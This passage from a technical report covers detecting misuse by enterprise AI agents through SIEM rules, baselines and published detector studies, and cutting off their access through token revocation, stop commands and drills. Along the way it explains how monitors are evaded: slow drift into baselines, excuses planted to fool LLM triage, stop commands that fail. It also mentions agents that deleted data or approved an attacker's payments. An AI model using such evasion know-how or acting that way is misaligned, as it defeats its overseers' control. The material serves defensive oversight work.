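Threshold rules are harder to set. Kale's suggested starting points include alerts for any identity that makes more than 100 requests a minute for over 30 seconds, and for agents that work steadily outside business hours. The billing agent makes about 2.5 calls a minute, so a hijacked copy could speed up almost fortyfold without reaching the limit. If all 200 agents shared one account, it would exceed the limit all day at 500 calls a minute. The business-hours rule would flag the billing agent every night because it repairs an overnight report. Kale expects problems like these, and warns that a team will learn to ignore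 a rule that an agent's legitimate work triggers daily.

### Matching entries from different systems

Some misuse shows up only when the SIEM compares two logs. The billing database may record an ordinary query from a valid account, while the PAM system has no record of granting anyone access. This rule looks for such cases:

```
for each database action D, five minutes after it arrives:

    grant = the PAM entry where
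        grant.account  = D.account
        grant.resource = "billing-db"
        D.time is between grant.start and grant.end,
            allowing 2 seconds for clock differences

    if there is no such grant:
        if the PAM logs are up to date:
            alert "database action without a grant"
        else:
            alert "PAM logs missing"
            check D again when they arrive

    else if D.table or D.operation is outside the grant:
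        alert "database action beyond its grant"
```

At 02:17:04, the account "tmp-6620" read the table "report_runs". The PAM system had created the account for that table three seconds earlier, so the rule raises no alert. It would raise one if an agent read the customer table using an old database password it had found in a file, much as the PocketOS agent found its token.

The five-minute wait gives slow log entries time to arrive, but it delays every alert by five minutes. Programs that don't use the PAM system, such as the nightly backup, need exceptions to the rule. Each exception should name the account, the machine and the hours, because an attacker who takes over an exempt account can use it without triggering an alert.

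### Departures from a baseline

A behavioural baseline is a statistical record of an identity's usual activity. To build one for the billing agent, the company chooses what to measure, such as rows read per task, tables used and addresses contacted. At 40 tasks a day, the agent produces 560 tasks in 14 days. Suppose those tasks read 200 rows on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The SIEM can then score a new task that reads x rows:

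z = (x − 200) / 50

A task that reads 450 rows scores 5, far outside the usual range. For a value such as a table name, the SIEM can check whether the agent has used it before.

The threshold matters a great deal at this volume. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) flags most measures at a score of 2, which about 2.3% of normally distributed values exceed by chance. At 8,000 tasks a day, that would produce about 184 flags a day for each measure the company tracks, even if nothing was wrong.

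The baseline also needs maintenance. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), which concerns logins to online services, recommends recalculating it on a fixed schedule, for example daily, over a recent window such as 14 days. Flagged events stay out of the calculation until someone resolves them, so that an attacker's activity doesn't gradually become normal. However, an attacker who increases the number of rows slowly enough may never trigger a flag, and that activity would then enter the baseline.

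Agents make baselines harder to use in several ways:

- **Changing tasks.** An agent that usually reads one table may need five when the fault is unusual. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, an article from the SIEM maker Splunk, warns that human standards may produce a flood of false alarms for agents, while treating them as ordinary automation risks missing real anomalies. Separate baselines for each kind of task help if the company can label tasks reliably.
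- **Model updates.** If a new model takes 45 calls to do what took 30, every task may look abnormal the next morning. The registry entry fixes the billing agent's model version, so the company can run test tasks on a new version and start a fresh baseline when it switches.
- **Few past runs.** A new agent has no history, so everything it does is a first. The logon study holds back novelty alerts until there is enough history, and meanwhile leans on the baseline of similar users. One common method gives an agent's own history a weight of n / (n + k). With k set at 50, an agent with 10 past runs would get one-sixth of its baseline from its own history and the rest from similar agents.
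- **Many instances under one name.** If all 200 agents share an account and one of them doubles its activity, the account's total rises by only 0.5%. Measuring each task separately avoids this, provided the logs include task numbers.

### How the methods compare in a simulated company

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) compared these methods on the same events. The events came from a simulated company with 200 people and 35 log sources, which produced about 415,000 events a day. The attacks were general ones, such as stolen sessions and insiders misusing privileges, and the study didn't include AI agents.

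| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Correlation rules, untuned | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| Correlation rules, tuned | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, combined across linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The last column is the most useful, because analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts. Tuning meant suppressing rules for the accounts and machines whose ordinary work kept triggering them. The last method also adds up weak signals about a person, their devices and the services they use. For attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, linking these signals raised the share detected from 62% to 81%, with at most ten false alarms a day. A simpler method of combining signals produced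 64% more false alarms when the list of which device belonged to whom was removed. A registry that links agents to their owners and accounts would probably be just as valuable, though nobody has measured this.

Canale also found that most methods missed bulk data theft that appeared in only one log. Adding a baseline for each account, table and hour of day caught 29 of 39 such cases without extra false alarms, whereas baselines that ignored the hour flagged nightly backups. Canale designed this fix after seeing the gap, so it may do less well on new attacks. New attacks were a problem for every method. On ten attack types written after the tuning, the detection rate fell from 85% to 22% for the tuned rules and from 97% to 30% for the combined method.

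### What SIEM products monitor

Some SIEM makers now sell baselines for agents. *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) describes a product that joins an agent's prompts, tool calls and data access into one timeline and raises alerts when something happens for the first time, such as a user or department triggering an AI guardrail, a filter that blocks forbidden prompts or outputs. In April, Exabeam added baselines of request volumes, token usage, tool invocations, web sessions and outbound activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026). Splunk's customer training covers unusual tool use, access to unexpected resources, changes in how often an agent acts and actions outside its established role.

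These are the makers' own descriptions of their products, and none includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Splunk's training ends with a demonstration in which its product catches a simulated attack, but this doesn't test how well the feature works.

The two makers disagree about what is missing. Chelmo argues that agents need a layer of behavioural detection in addition to a SIEM. Sharad says existing behavioural analytics can already do most of the detection, and that the main difficulty is getting detailed records from the agents. The research gives Sharad's point some support.

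### Tests on agents' records

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 4,402 benchmark sessions, 3,797 of them attacked. One measure was the chance that a detector scores an attacked session higher than a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. The same type of detector scored 0.92 when given the text of the arguments and responses. Most of the attacks changed what the tools received or returned, but not the choice of tools. A company that sends its SIEM only the counts and names of calls can therefore expect to miss many attacks.

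Zavrak also warns that earlier results may be inflated. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the score without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had learned which tools each task normally used.

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on more than 80,000 examples and used it to classify 30 workflow records. One harmless workflow queried a database, generated a PDF and emailed the report. The model classified it as data exfiltration, which suggests it would flag much of what the billing agent's company does every day. Del Rosario attributes the error to the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks.

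The best evidence from a working company is in *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026), which describes a detector built for coding agents at Uber. A program on each laptop collects the agent's prompts, stated reasoning and tool calls. One language model discards clearly harmless sessions, and a second investigates the rest using the tools' source code, the company's policies and a library of known attacks. Li and colleagues also tested the detector on 302 simulated tasks that averaged 28.5 tool calls each.

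| Study | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulated tasks | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 | 18.5 seconds of analysis on average |
| Zavrak, best detector on the main benchmark | 93% | 7% | After the session ends |
| Del Rosario | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 | Not reported |

At 8,000 tasks a day, Zavrak's 7% false-alarm rate would produce more than 560 false alarms daily. Even with no false alarms in 260 tasks, the true rate could still be about 1.1%, or roughly 90 a day.

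The detector's results were different in daily use at Uber, where by the time of the paper it had been running for over ten months and covered more than 7,200 machines and 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Another 17% were real but harmless, largely the work of Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms, many from long sessions on large collections of code. Getting half of the alerts right is a very good result for this kind of work, but it depends on leaked credentials being common. Li and colleagues also have no way to count the attacks that the detector missed.

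*Owner-Harm* (2026) reports on another system in production, which ran silently beside an existing set of rules for 11 days and 30,204 agent calls. It flagged 157 calls that the rules had allowed, most of them in workflows that read data and then sent it somewhere the owner might not trust. It also flagged four legitimate calls. The system's developer reviewed only a sample of the 157 and knew the system's verdicts during the review, so the result needs an independent check.

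None of these studies tests a SIEM on agents in a working enterprise. Li and colleagues studied a working enterprise but built their own detector. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested existing log-analysis products, but on 75 laboratory scenarios that weren't specific to agents. Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring platform, detected 16 of the 51 anomalies with one false alarm, and OpenSearch's anomaly detector detected 13 with none. The best language model in the study detected 45 with two false alarms.

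### Mistakes are harder to find than attacks

Boston and colleagues planted errors in the documents given to an early-stage auditing agent and monitored 220 runs. Their monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. Faults in how the system's parts fitted together affected the runs so much that they hid the planted errors. The researchers conclude that a company should fix such faults before expecting to detect individual mistakes. This seems reasonable, although they tested only one immature system with synthetic documents.

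Checking outcomes may work better for simple jobs. If the billing agent misreads the error code and restarts a healthy service, its log entries match those of a correct repair, but the report will still be broken. A rule that alerts when the report fails within ten minutes of a repair would catch the mistake without anyone judging the agent's reasoning.

### Why most alerts are false

Rare events produce mostly false alarms, even with an accurate detector. Suppose one in 100,000 of the company's 240,000 daily tool calls is harmful, or 2.4 a day. A detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

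- Real alerts: 2.4 × 0.9 = 2.16
- False alerts: about 240,000 × 0.001 = 240
- Share of alerts that are real: 2.16 / 242.16 = 0.9%

At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take five full-time analysts a combined 40 hours a day, and they would find about two harmful calls. Catching every harmful call would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 8%, so the company should reduce false alarms first.

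Grouping alerts by task may leave fewer cases to review. If an odd but harmless task tends to trigger four false alerts, the 240 alerts become 60 cases. But if the false alerts are scattered at random across 8,000 tasks, they fall in about 236 different tasks, so grouping barely reduces the number of cases. Grouping helps more with attacks that take several steps. If a task contains three harmful calls and the detector misses each one independently 10% of the time, it will miss all three in only one in 1,000 such tasks.

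PAM records can narrow the list further. Suppose they show that 95% of the false cases involve low-risk reads within a valid grant, and that 20% of the real ones do too. Moving all of these to a low-priority queue would leave:

| What analysts see first | False | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert per call | 240 | 2.16 | 0.9% |
| Alerts grouped by task | 60 | 2.16 | 3.5% |
| Grouped, without low-risk reads inside a valid grant | 3 | 1.73 | 37% |

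The percentages for grouping and PAM context are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. In the last row, about three real cases a week go into the low-priority queue. These are cases in which an agent misuses access it properly holds, so analysts should regularly check a sample of that queue.

There is little evidence yet on how well grouping alerts works. Canale's simulation contained about 35 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would face. Canale acknowledges that at a realistic attack rate, false cases would fill the analysts' day unless the system merged related alerts, which the study did not try.

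A language model could review the alerts before people see them. In Canale's tests, models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had found, closing every alert for them. Attackers could make this worse by writing a plausible excuse in a field they controlled, such as that an engineering team had authorised a program for an urgent fix. Sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts worked much better. With that rule and better detection in the earlier stages, the model missed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulated periods, and four of 23 in three new ones.

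New rules also need a trial before anyone relies on them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that ran on a production agent without taking any action. On its first day, it wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as fabricated content. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alert. A monitor that raises no alerts may be missing problems, so a company should plant a few test cases during the trial.

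### When the logs look legitimate

The most difficult case is an agent that misuses its valid access, like the procurement agent that approved an attacker's payments. Suppose a malicious note makes the billing agent copy customers' debts into a report it is allowed to send. The agent is using the credential for its intended task, the PAM system has a matching grant, and the agent has read the debt table many times before, so none of the three methods has an obvious basis for an alert.

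Test results are poor here too. Li and colleagues' detector performed worst on attacks that abused permissions, catching only one of five. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as a file path, and 87% of those that changed both input and output.

The SIEM can still compare what the user asked for with what the agent did, but only if it has the prompt or a reliable label for the task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent then reads the login keys on the laptop and contacts a website. Each step might be permitted, but together they don't fit the request.

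The company can also add a decoy, such as a fake customer record or password that no legitimate task needs. Any use of it is suspicious, even if the agent's credentials are valid. Finance staff may discover misuse independently when a supplier complains about a missing payment. Investigators can then look for other affected tasks that never raised an alert.

### When the damage comes first

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but the correlation rule for the billing database waits five minutes before checking an entry. Uber's program collects records from laptops once an hour, and Li and colleagues found that credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. Human review adds further delay. In Canale's simulation, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Kale cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 58% of organisations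 took five hours or more to discover incidents involving agents.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that SIEM was built for events that have already happened, and that a monitor should inspect the intentions expressed in an agent's instructions before the agent acts. This is right for irreversible actions, and it is a reason to put the check in the gateway that can refuse the call. But intentions can be ambiguous. For example, an instruction to send a summary to an outside address may be an attack or an ordinary part of the job.

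A late alert can still limit further damage. If a hostile note has reached the billing agent, the security team can remove the note before other agents read it, and the SIEM can trigger the billing agent's automatic suspension. If a password has leaked, the alert identifies which one to replace. If an agent has deleted or changed records, the logs show which ones to restore and from what time, so the company doesn't have to roll back a whole day's work.

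Detecting exposed credentials late can still help prevent future exposures. After finding hundreds of them, Uber added a check that scans prompts for secrets and can block them before they reach the agent. It flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real. The check works because passwords and keys often have recognisable patterns, but Li and colleagues say such simple checks fail when an attack can be recognised only from its context.

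## Reviewing, revoking and cutting off access

An alert about the billing agent is useful only if someone can then take its access away. But most access should end for more routine reasons than an attack, such as a project finishing, an owner changing jobs, or an agent no longer using a permission. A company that reliably revokes access in these cases has less to cut off in an emergency.

### Access reviews for people and for agents

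Many companies review their staff's access periodically. Each quarter, for example, the identity system sends every manager a list of what her team can access. She approves or rejects each item, the system removes the access she rejected, and the company stores her decisions for its auditors. Microsoft's version covers groups, applications and sites. The method relies on the manager knowing what her staff do.

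Access reviews often go badly even for human users. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Gets AI-Powered Tool to Streamline Access Decisions* attributes this to the number of decisions and the lack of information about what access people actually use.

Agents make both problems worse. If the company's 200 agents hold 15 permissions each, a review takes 3,000 decisions, or 50 hours at one minute per decision. To judge a line such as "report-service: restart", the manager would have to know how the agent repairs reports. Microsoft says the sponsors responsible for access reviews in Entra are business representatives without technical administrative access. Approving is also safer for the manager. If she removes a permission the agent needs, the billing report fails and people complain, whereas an unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble until someone misuses it.

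Software can do most of the checking and leave people the few cases that need judgement:

| What to look for | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A permission unused for a set period | The agent's permissions and the gateway's logs | Warn the owner, then remove it |
| A missing owner | The registry and the staff directory | Find a new owner by a deadline, or suspend the agent |
| An expired purpose | The registry's expiry dates | Suspend the agent unless the owner renews it |
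| A combination no one approved | All the agent's permissions together | Ask a person |

A person needs to review combinations of permissions because each permission may look reasonable on its own. One manager might let an agent read customers' notes in March, and another might let it send external email in June, without anyone considering whether it should be able to do both.

How long access can go unused before it is disabled should depend on how often the agent works. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025) reproduces a US military rule for inactive accounts, and the Australian rule for privileged access allows 45 days. Either limit would suit the billing agent, which works every night, but would cut off an agent that closes the financial accounts once a year. That agent could request its access each year through the credential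 broker.

An expiry date ends an agent's access unless someone renews it. In Entra, administrators can grant an agent an "access package", a bundle of permissions with an end date. Microsoft explains that the agent's sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches, and that the agent loses the access if she does nothing. She may still renew it without thinking. *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted directly, outside a package, lack expiry, approval and audit controls, so a company has to find those permissions separately. Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that regular reviews of agents were still manual, with more automation planned.

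### When an agent's owner leaves

Suppose the lead of the billing operations team resigns. If the agent runs under her account, closing the account stops the agent, perhaps halfway through a repair. If it uses an API key she created, the key may keep working for years with nobody responsible for it. Giving the agent its own identity and making a team its owner avoids both problems.

Sources disagree about what Entra does when an agent's sponsor leaves. Microsoft's overview says sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, but its instructions list the transfer as a task that administrators add to a workflow for departing staff. Simform, a software consultancy, concludes that only the configured task transfers sponsorship, and that the sponsor must have a manager on record. Yet Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without a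 workflow, the agents transfer silently. A company can settle the question by removing a test account that sponsors a test agent.

A manager who inherits 12 agents she has never heard of is their owner only in the company's records. The company could give her 30 days to confirm which ones she needs and then suspend the rest.

Retiring an agent takes more than switching off one account. Rencore, which sells governance software, looks for half-retired agents, whose user account and mailbox no longer work but whose identity can still obtain tokens. South distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from de-provisioning it, which permanently removes the identity and its permissions. After revocation alone, the agent may still have registrations and trust relationships that an attacker could revive. To retire the billing agent, the company's directory should delete its accounts in other systems,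 remove its name from their access lists and transfer any data it owns to someone else. The registry entry should stay, marked as retired, so that investigators can still interpret old logs.

### Cutting off an agent in an emergency

Now suppose an analyst concludes at 02:40 that a hostile note has taken control of the billing agent. The company should then:

1. Stop new tasks. An administrator closes the agent's task queue and switches off its timers, including the one that starts it at 03:00.
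2. Suspend the agent's identity so that it cannot obtain new tokens. The policy decision point should also refuse every call from that identity, which blocks calls through the gateway whatever tokens the agent still holds.
3. Revoke its refresh tokens and access tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so an agent that keeps one can carry on after its access token expires.
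4. End its open sessions, since a database connection or browser login can outlast the credential that opened it.
5. Replace every secret the agent could have read, and disable the old ones.
6. Stop its sub-agents and cancel any jobs it has queued in other systems.
7. Reverse its completed actions where possible.

The company should suspend the agent's identity before revoking its tokens, because otherwise the agent can log in again. It should also stop the agent before replacing the secrets, because an attacker may read the new ones while the agent is still running. The list of secrets to replace should include everything the agent's account could open, because the logs may not show every file it read.

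The people with authority to review, revoke or cut off an agent's access may be asleep at 02:40. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account.

The night-shift engineer is in a similar position if only administrators can disable an agent. Microsoft lets an agent's owners and sponsors disable it from a self-service page, but she may not be an owner or a sponsor. A company could give everyone on duty a control that can only stop agents, since a mistaken stop is usually much easier to undo than a mistaken deletion.

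Administrators also have to choose how many agents to stop. In Entra, they can disable one agent identity or the blueprint behind it. Microsoft says disabling the blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents", which is useful if someone has stolen the blueprint's credentials but excessive if only one of its 200 agents has read a bad note.

The usual standard for the third step, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), is designed to let an application cancel its own tokens, for example when a user logs out. The request has to contain the token and come from the application that received it. A security team usually can't meet either condition, so it depends on the administrative functions of its authorisation server. A draft standard, *Global Token Revocation* (IETF, 2026), would let an authorised tool cancel all of a named user's tokens in one request.

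Sub-agents and queued jobs are the hardest to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the first token and sees the local program exit. All three observations are correct, but a queue at another provider has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it. Deleting the worker might be wrong, because it may also be doing legitimate work for someone else.

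In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the issuer stops granting anything under the old authority, and each service that could carry out an action refuses requests that depend on that authority. Work that someone else has independently authorised can continue. In a small simulated test, a delayed action still went through after cancellation alone and when only the issuer had acted. It failed once the receiving service also refused the old authority. If a service cannot confirm its state, they report the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success after a timeout.

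Reversing an agent's actions depends on preparation. The company can restore a billing record if it saved a copy, after checking that nobody has legitimately changed the record since, but it cannot unsend an email. Stopping the agent may also leave its work undone. In another scenario from *The Law of Stop*, an agent diverts power away from a country's desalination plants, and the water supply takes days to recover even after the agent is halted. For the billing agent, the plan only has to name someone who can repair the report by hand.

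### Tokens that outlive revocation

The token in the billing example is self-contained, so the database can check it without contacting the authorisation server. The check is fast and works even if that server is down. But if an administrator revokes the token at 02:40, the token itself doesn't change, so the database will accept it until it expires. "OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation", by Lodderstedt and colleagues, requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

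One solution is to make tokens expire sooner. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests lifetimes of about five minutes, though each renewal adds some delay. South recommends also limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can perform many operations in five minutes. This limit requires counting operations, so it works best at a gateway that every call passes through.

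With token introspection, an IETF standard, the database checks with the authorisation server whether an agent's token is still active when the agent presents it. If the database checks every time, revocation takes effect on the next call. The company's agents make about eight calls a second, which is a light load for such a server, but a server outage would stop all of them. Storing each result for a minute reduces that dependence but lets a revoked token work for up to a minute longer.

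The server can also notify the database. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for systems to send each other security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as "session revoked" and "credential change". The OpenID Foundation wrote CAEP to cover "human or robotic users". When the company suspends the billing agent, its identity provider sends an event to each subscribed service, and the service ends the agent's session without waiting for the token to expire. This avoids a query on every call, but a service that misses the event or ignores it will keep accepting the token.

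The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, along with SGNL, Tulshibagwale's own company. Adopters can support different features, because the *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) sets minimum features for three kinds of event but doesn't require a product to support all three. A buyer should ask whether the product receives "session revoked" events, and whether it applies them to agents' tokens as well as to people's logins.

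### How many calls get through

The billing agent makes 2.5 calls a minute. Suppose its first harmful call triggers an alert, and that it renewed its 15-minute token just before the company revoked its access:

| Event | Minutes since the first harmful call | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| The logs reach the SIEM | 2 | 5 |
| The analyst decides to act | 12 | 30 |
| The company revokes access | 13 | about 32 |
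| The last token expires | 28 | 70 |

More than half of the 70 calls come after the company officially revokes the agent's access. If the token had been halfway through its lifetime, the total would be about 51. With five-minute tokens, it would be at most 45.

The analyst's ten minutes are the longest delay before revocation. Automating that decision and stopping old tokens from working have different effects:

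| Who decides | Old token works for 15 more minutes | Services refuse the old token at once |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst | 70 calls | about 32 calls |
| The SIEM, automatically | 45 calls | about 7 calls |

In this example, fixing the tokens saves more calls than automating the decision and carries no risk of suspending the wrong agent. The gateway alone can provide much of this benefit, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the database.

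These assumptions are also favourable because they leave out the five minutes that the billing database's correlation rule waits before raising an alert, which would add about 12 calls to every total. None of these measures helps if the first call is a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Letting the SIEM suspend agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Whether the SIEM should suspend the agent altogether depends on how often the alert is right.

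Automatic suspension would be unworkable with the detector that raised 240 false alerts a day. If each false alert stopped an agent for 30 minutes, the company would lose up to 120 agent-hours a day, out of the 1,600 that its 200 agents work at eight hours each. With the filtered list, which has three false cases a day, it would lose only 1.5.

The harm that suspension prevents matters as well. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, H the harm that a prompt suspension prevents when an alert is real, and C the cost of an unnecessary suspension. Suspending automatically is worthwhile on average if:

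p × H > (1 − p) × C

For the unfiltered alerts, p is 0.9%, so H has to be about 110 times C. For the filtered list, p is 37%, so H only has to be about 1.7 times C. An agent that can change customers' bills could easily meet this lower threshold, but one that summarises meeting notes might not.

A company can therefore let the SIEM act alone on alerts that are almost always right, such as someone using the agent's credential on the wrong machine. For a weaker alert, the SIEM could block changes but let the agent keep reading "report_runs" while an analyst investigates. Blocking changes wouldn't stop an agent from stealing data, so the SIEM should also block reads of sensitive tables.

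False alarms can also arrive together. After a model update, all 200 agents may deviate from their baselines on the same morning, and a SIEM that suspended each one would cause a company-wide outage. An attacker who learned what triggers a suspension could cause the same outage on purpose. The SIEM should therefore limit automatic suspensions, perhaps to five agents an hour, and require a person to approve any more. Alerts about stolen credentials could be exempt from the limit.

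### Stop commands that don't stop everything

An administrator who presses "cancel" on an agent platform probably expects the agent to do nothing more. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, prevent further actions after a cancellation, after a time limit expires and during a pause for human approval. None did so consistently.

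In some tests, the framework reported that it had cancelled a task, but a tool that was already running finished its work afterwards. Approval pauses had a related flaw. If an agent requested two actions at once and one needed approval, the framework held that one and carried out the other. A person who then rejected the held action could not undo the one already carried out.

Khan also ran four language models on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger this flaw. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead during the approval pause. The count ranged from none of 300 runs with DeepSeek's model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. On more ordinary customer service tasks, models usually made changes one at a time, so the conditions for the flaw rarely arose. Newer models may behave differently, but the underlying fault is in the frameworks.

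The repair is a separate program, outside the framework, that must permit every action before it goes ahead. It holds actions awaiting approval and refuses any that a person has rejected, that it has already released once or that come from a cancelled task. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with this program in place, no action went ahead during a pause. The check added about a millisecond to each change.

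Like any gateway, the program protects only against actions that pass through it, although Khan also showed how the operating system can block a tool's other network connections. The program cannot recall an action it has already released. For the billing agent, the gateway rather than the agent platform should therefore determine whether a task has stopped.

### Testing revocation with a timed drill

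A message confirming revocation is weak evidence that it worked. AuthHero, an open-source login system, returns a success code when a program asks it to revoke an access token, but does nothing to the token. An administrator who saw only the success code would think the token had been revoked. AuthHero's documentation explains this behavior and advises revoking the session or refresh token instead.

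A drill shows what stops when a company cuts off an agent's access. The company sets up a test agent with the same kinds of credentials as the billing agent and has it write a numbered row to a test table every few seconds. The agent also starts a sub-agent, queues a job for ten minutes later and leaves one request waiting for approval. Someone then raises a test alert without warning the analysts, and the team follows its emergency procedure. The last row in the table shows when the agent lost access, and the team can compare that with the time its tools reported.

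The team should also check each way the agent might continue:

| Check | Result if revocation works |
|---|---|
| Present a saved copy of the access token to every service | Each service refuses it within the time the company has set |
| Try to exchange the refresh token | The authorisation server refuses |
| Send a query through a database connection opened earlier | The connection has closed |
| Approve the waiting request | Nothing happens |
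| Wait for the queued job and watch the sub-agent | Neither makes any change |
| Log in with a secret the agent could read | The old secret fails, and the programs that need the new one still work |
| Restore a record that the agent changed | The record matches the saved copy |

The team should count any check it cannot complete as a failure, for example when an outside supplier cannot show whether it cancelled a job. The team should also run at least one drill at night, with only the staff normally on duty.

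One successful drill may be luck, because the result can depend on whether the stop command takes effect before the actions the agent has already started are complete. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a stop test that failed once in ten grouped runs, and its developers could not find the cause. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, five drills will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A company is unlikely to run 29 drills with its night staff, but it can automate the technical checks and run them after every change to the agent platform, the gateway or the authorisation server.
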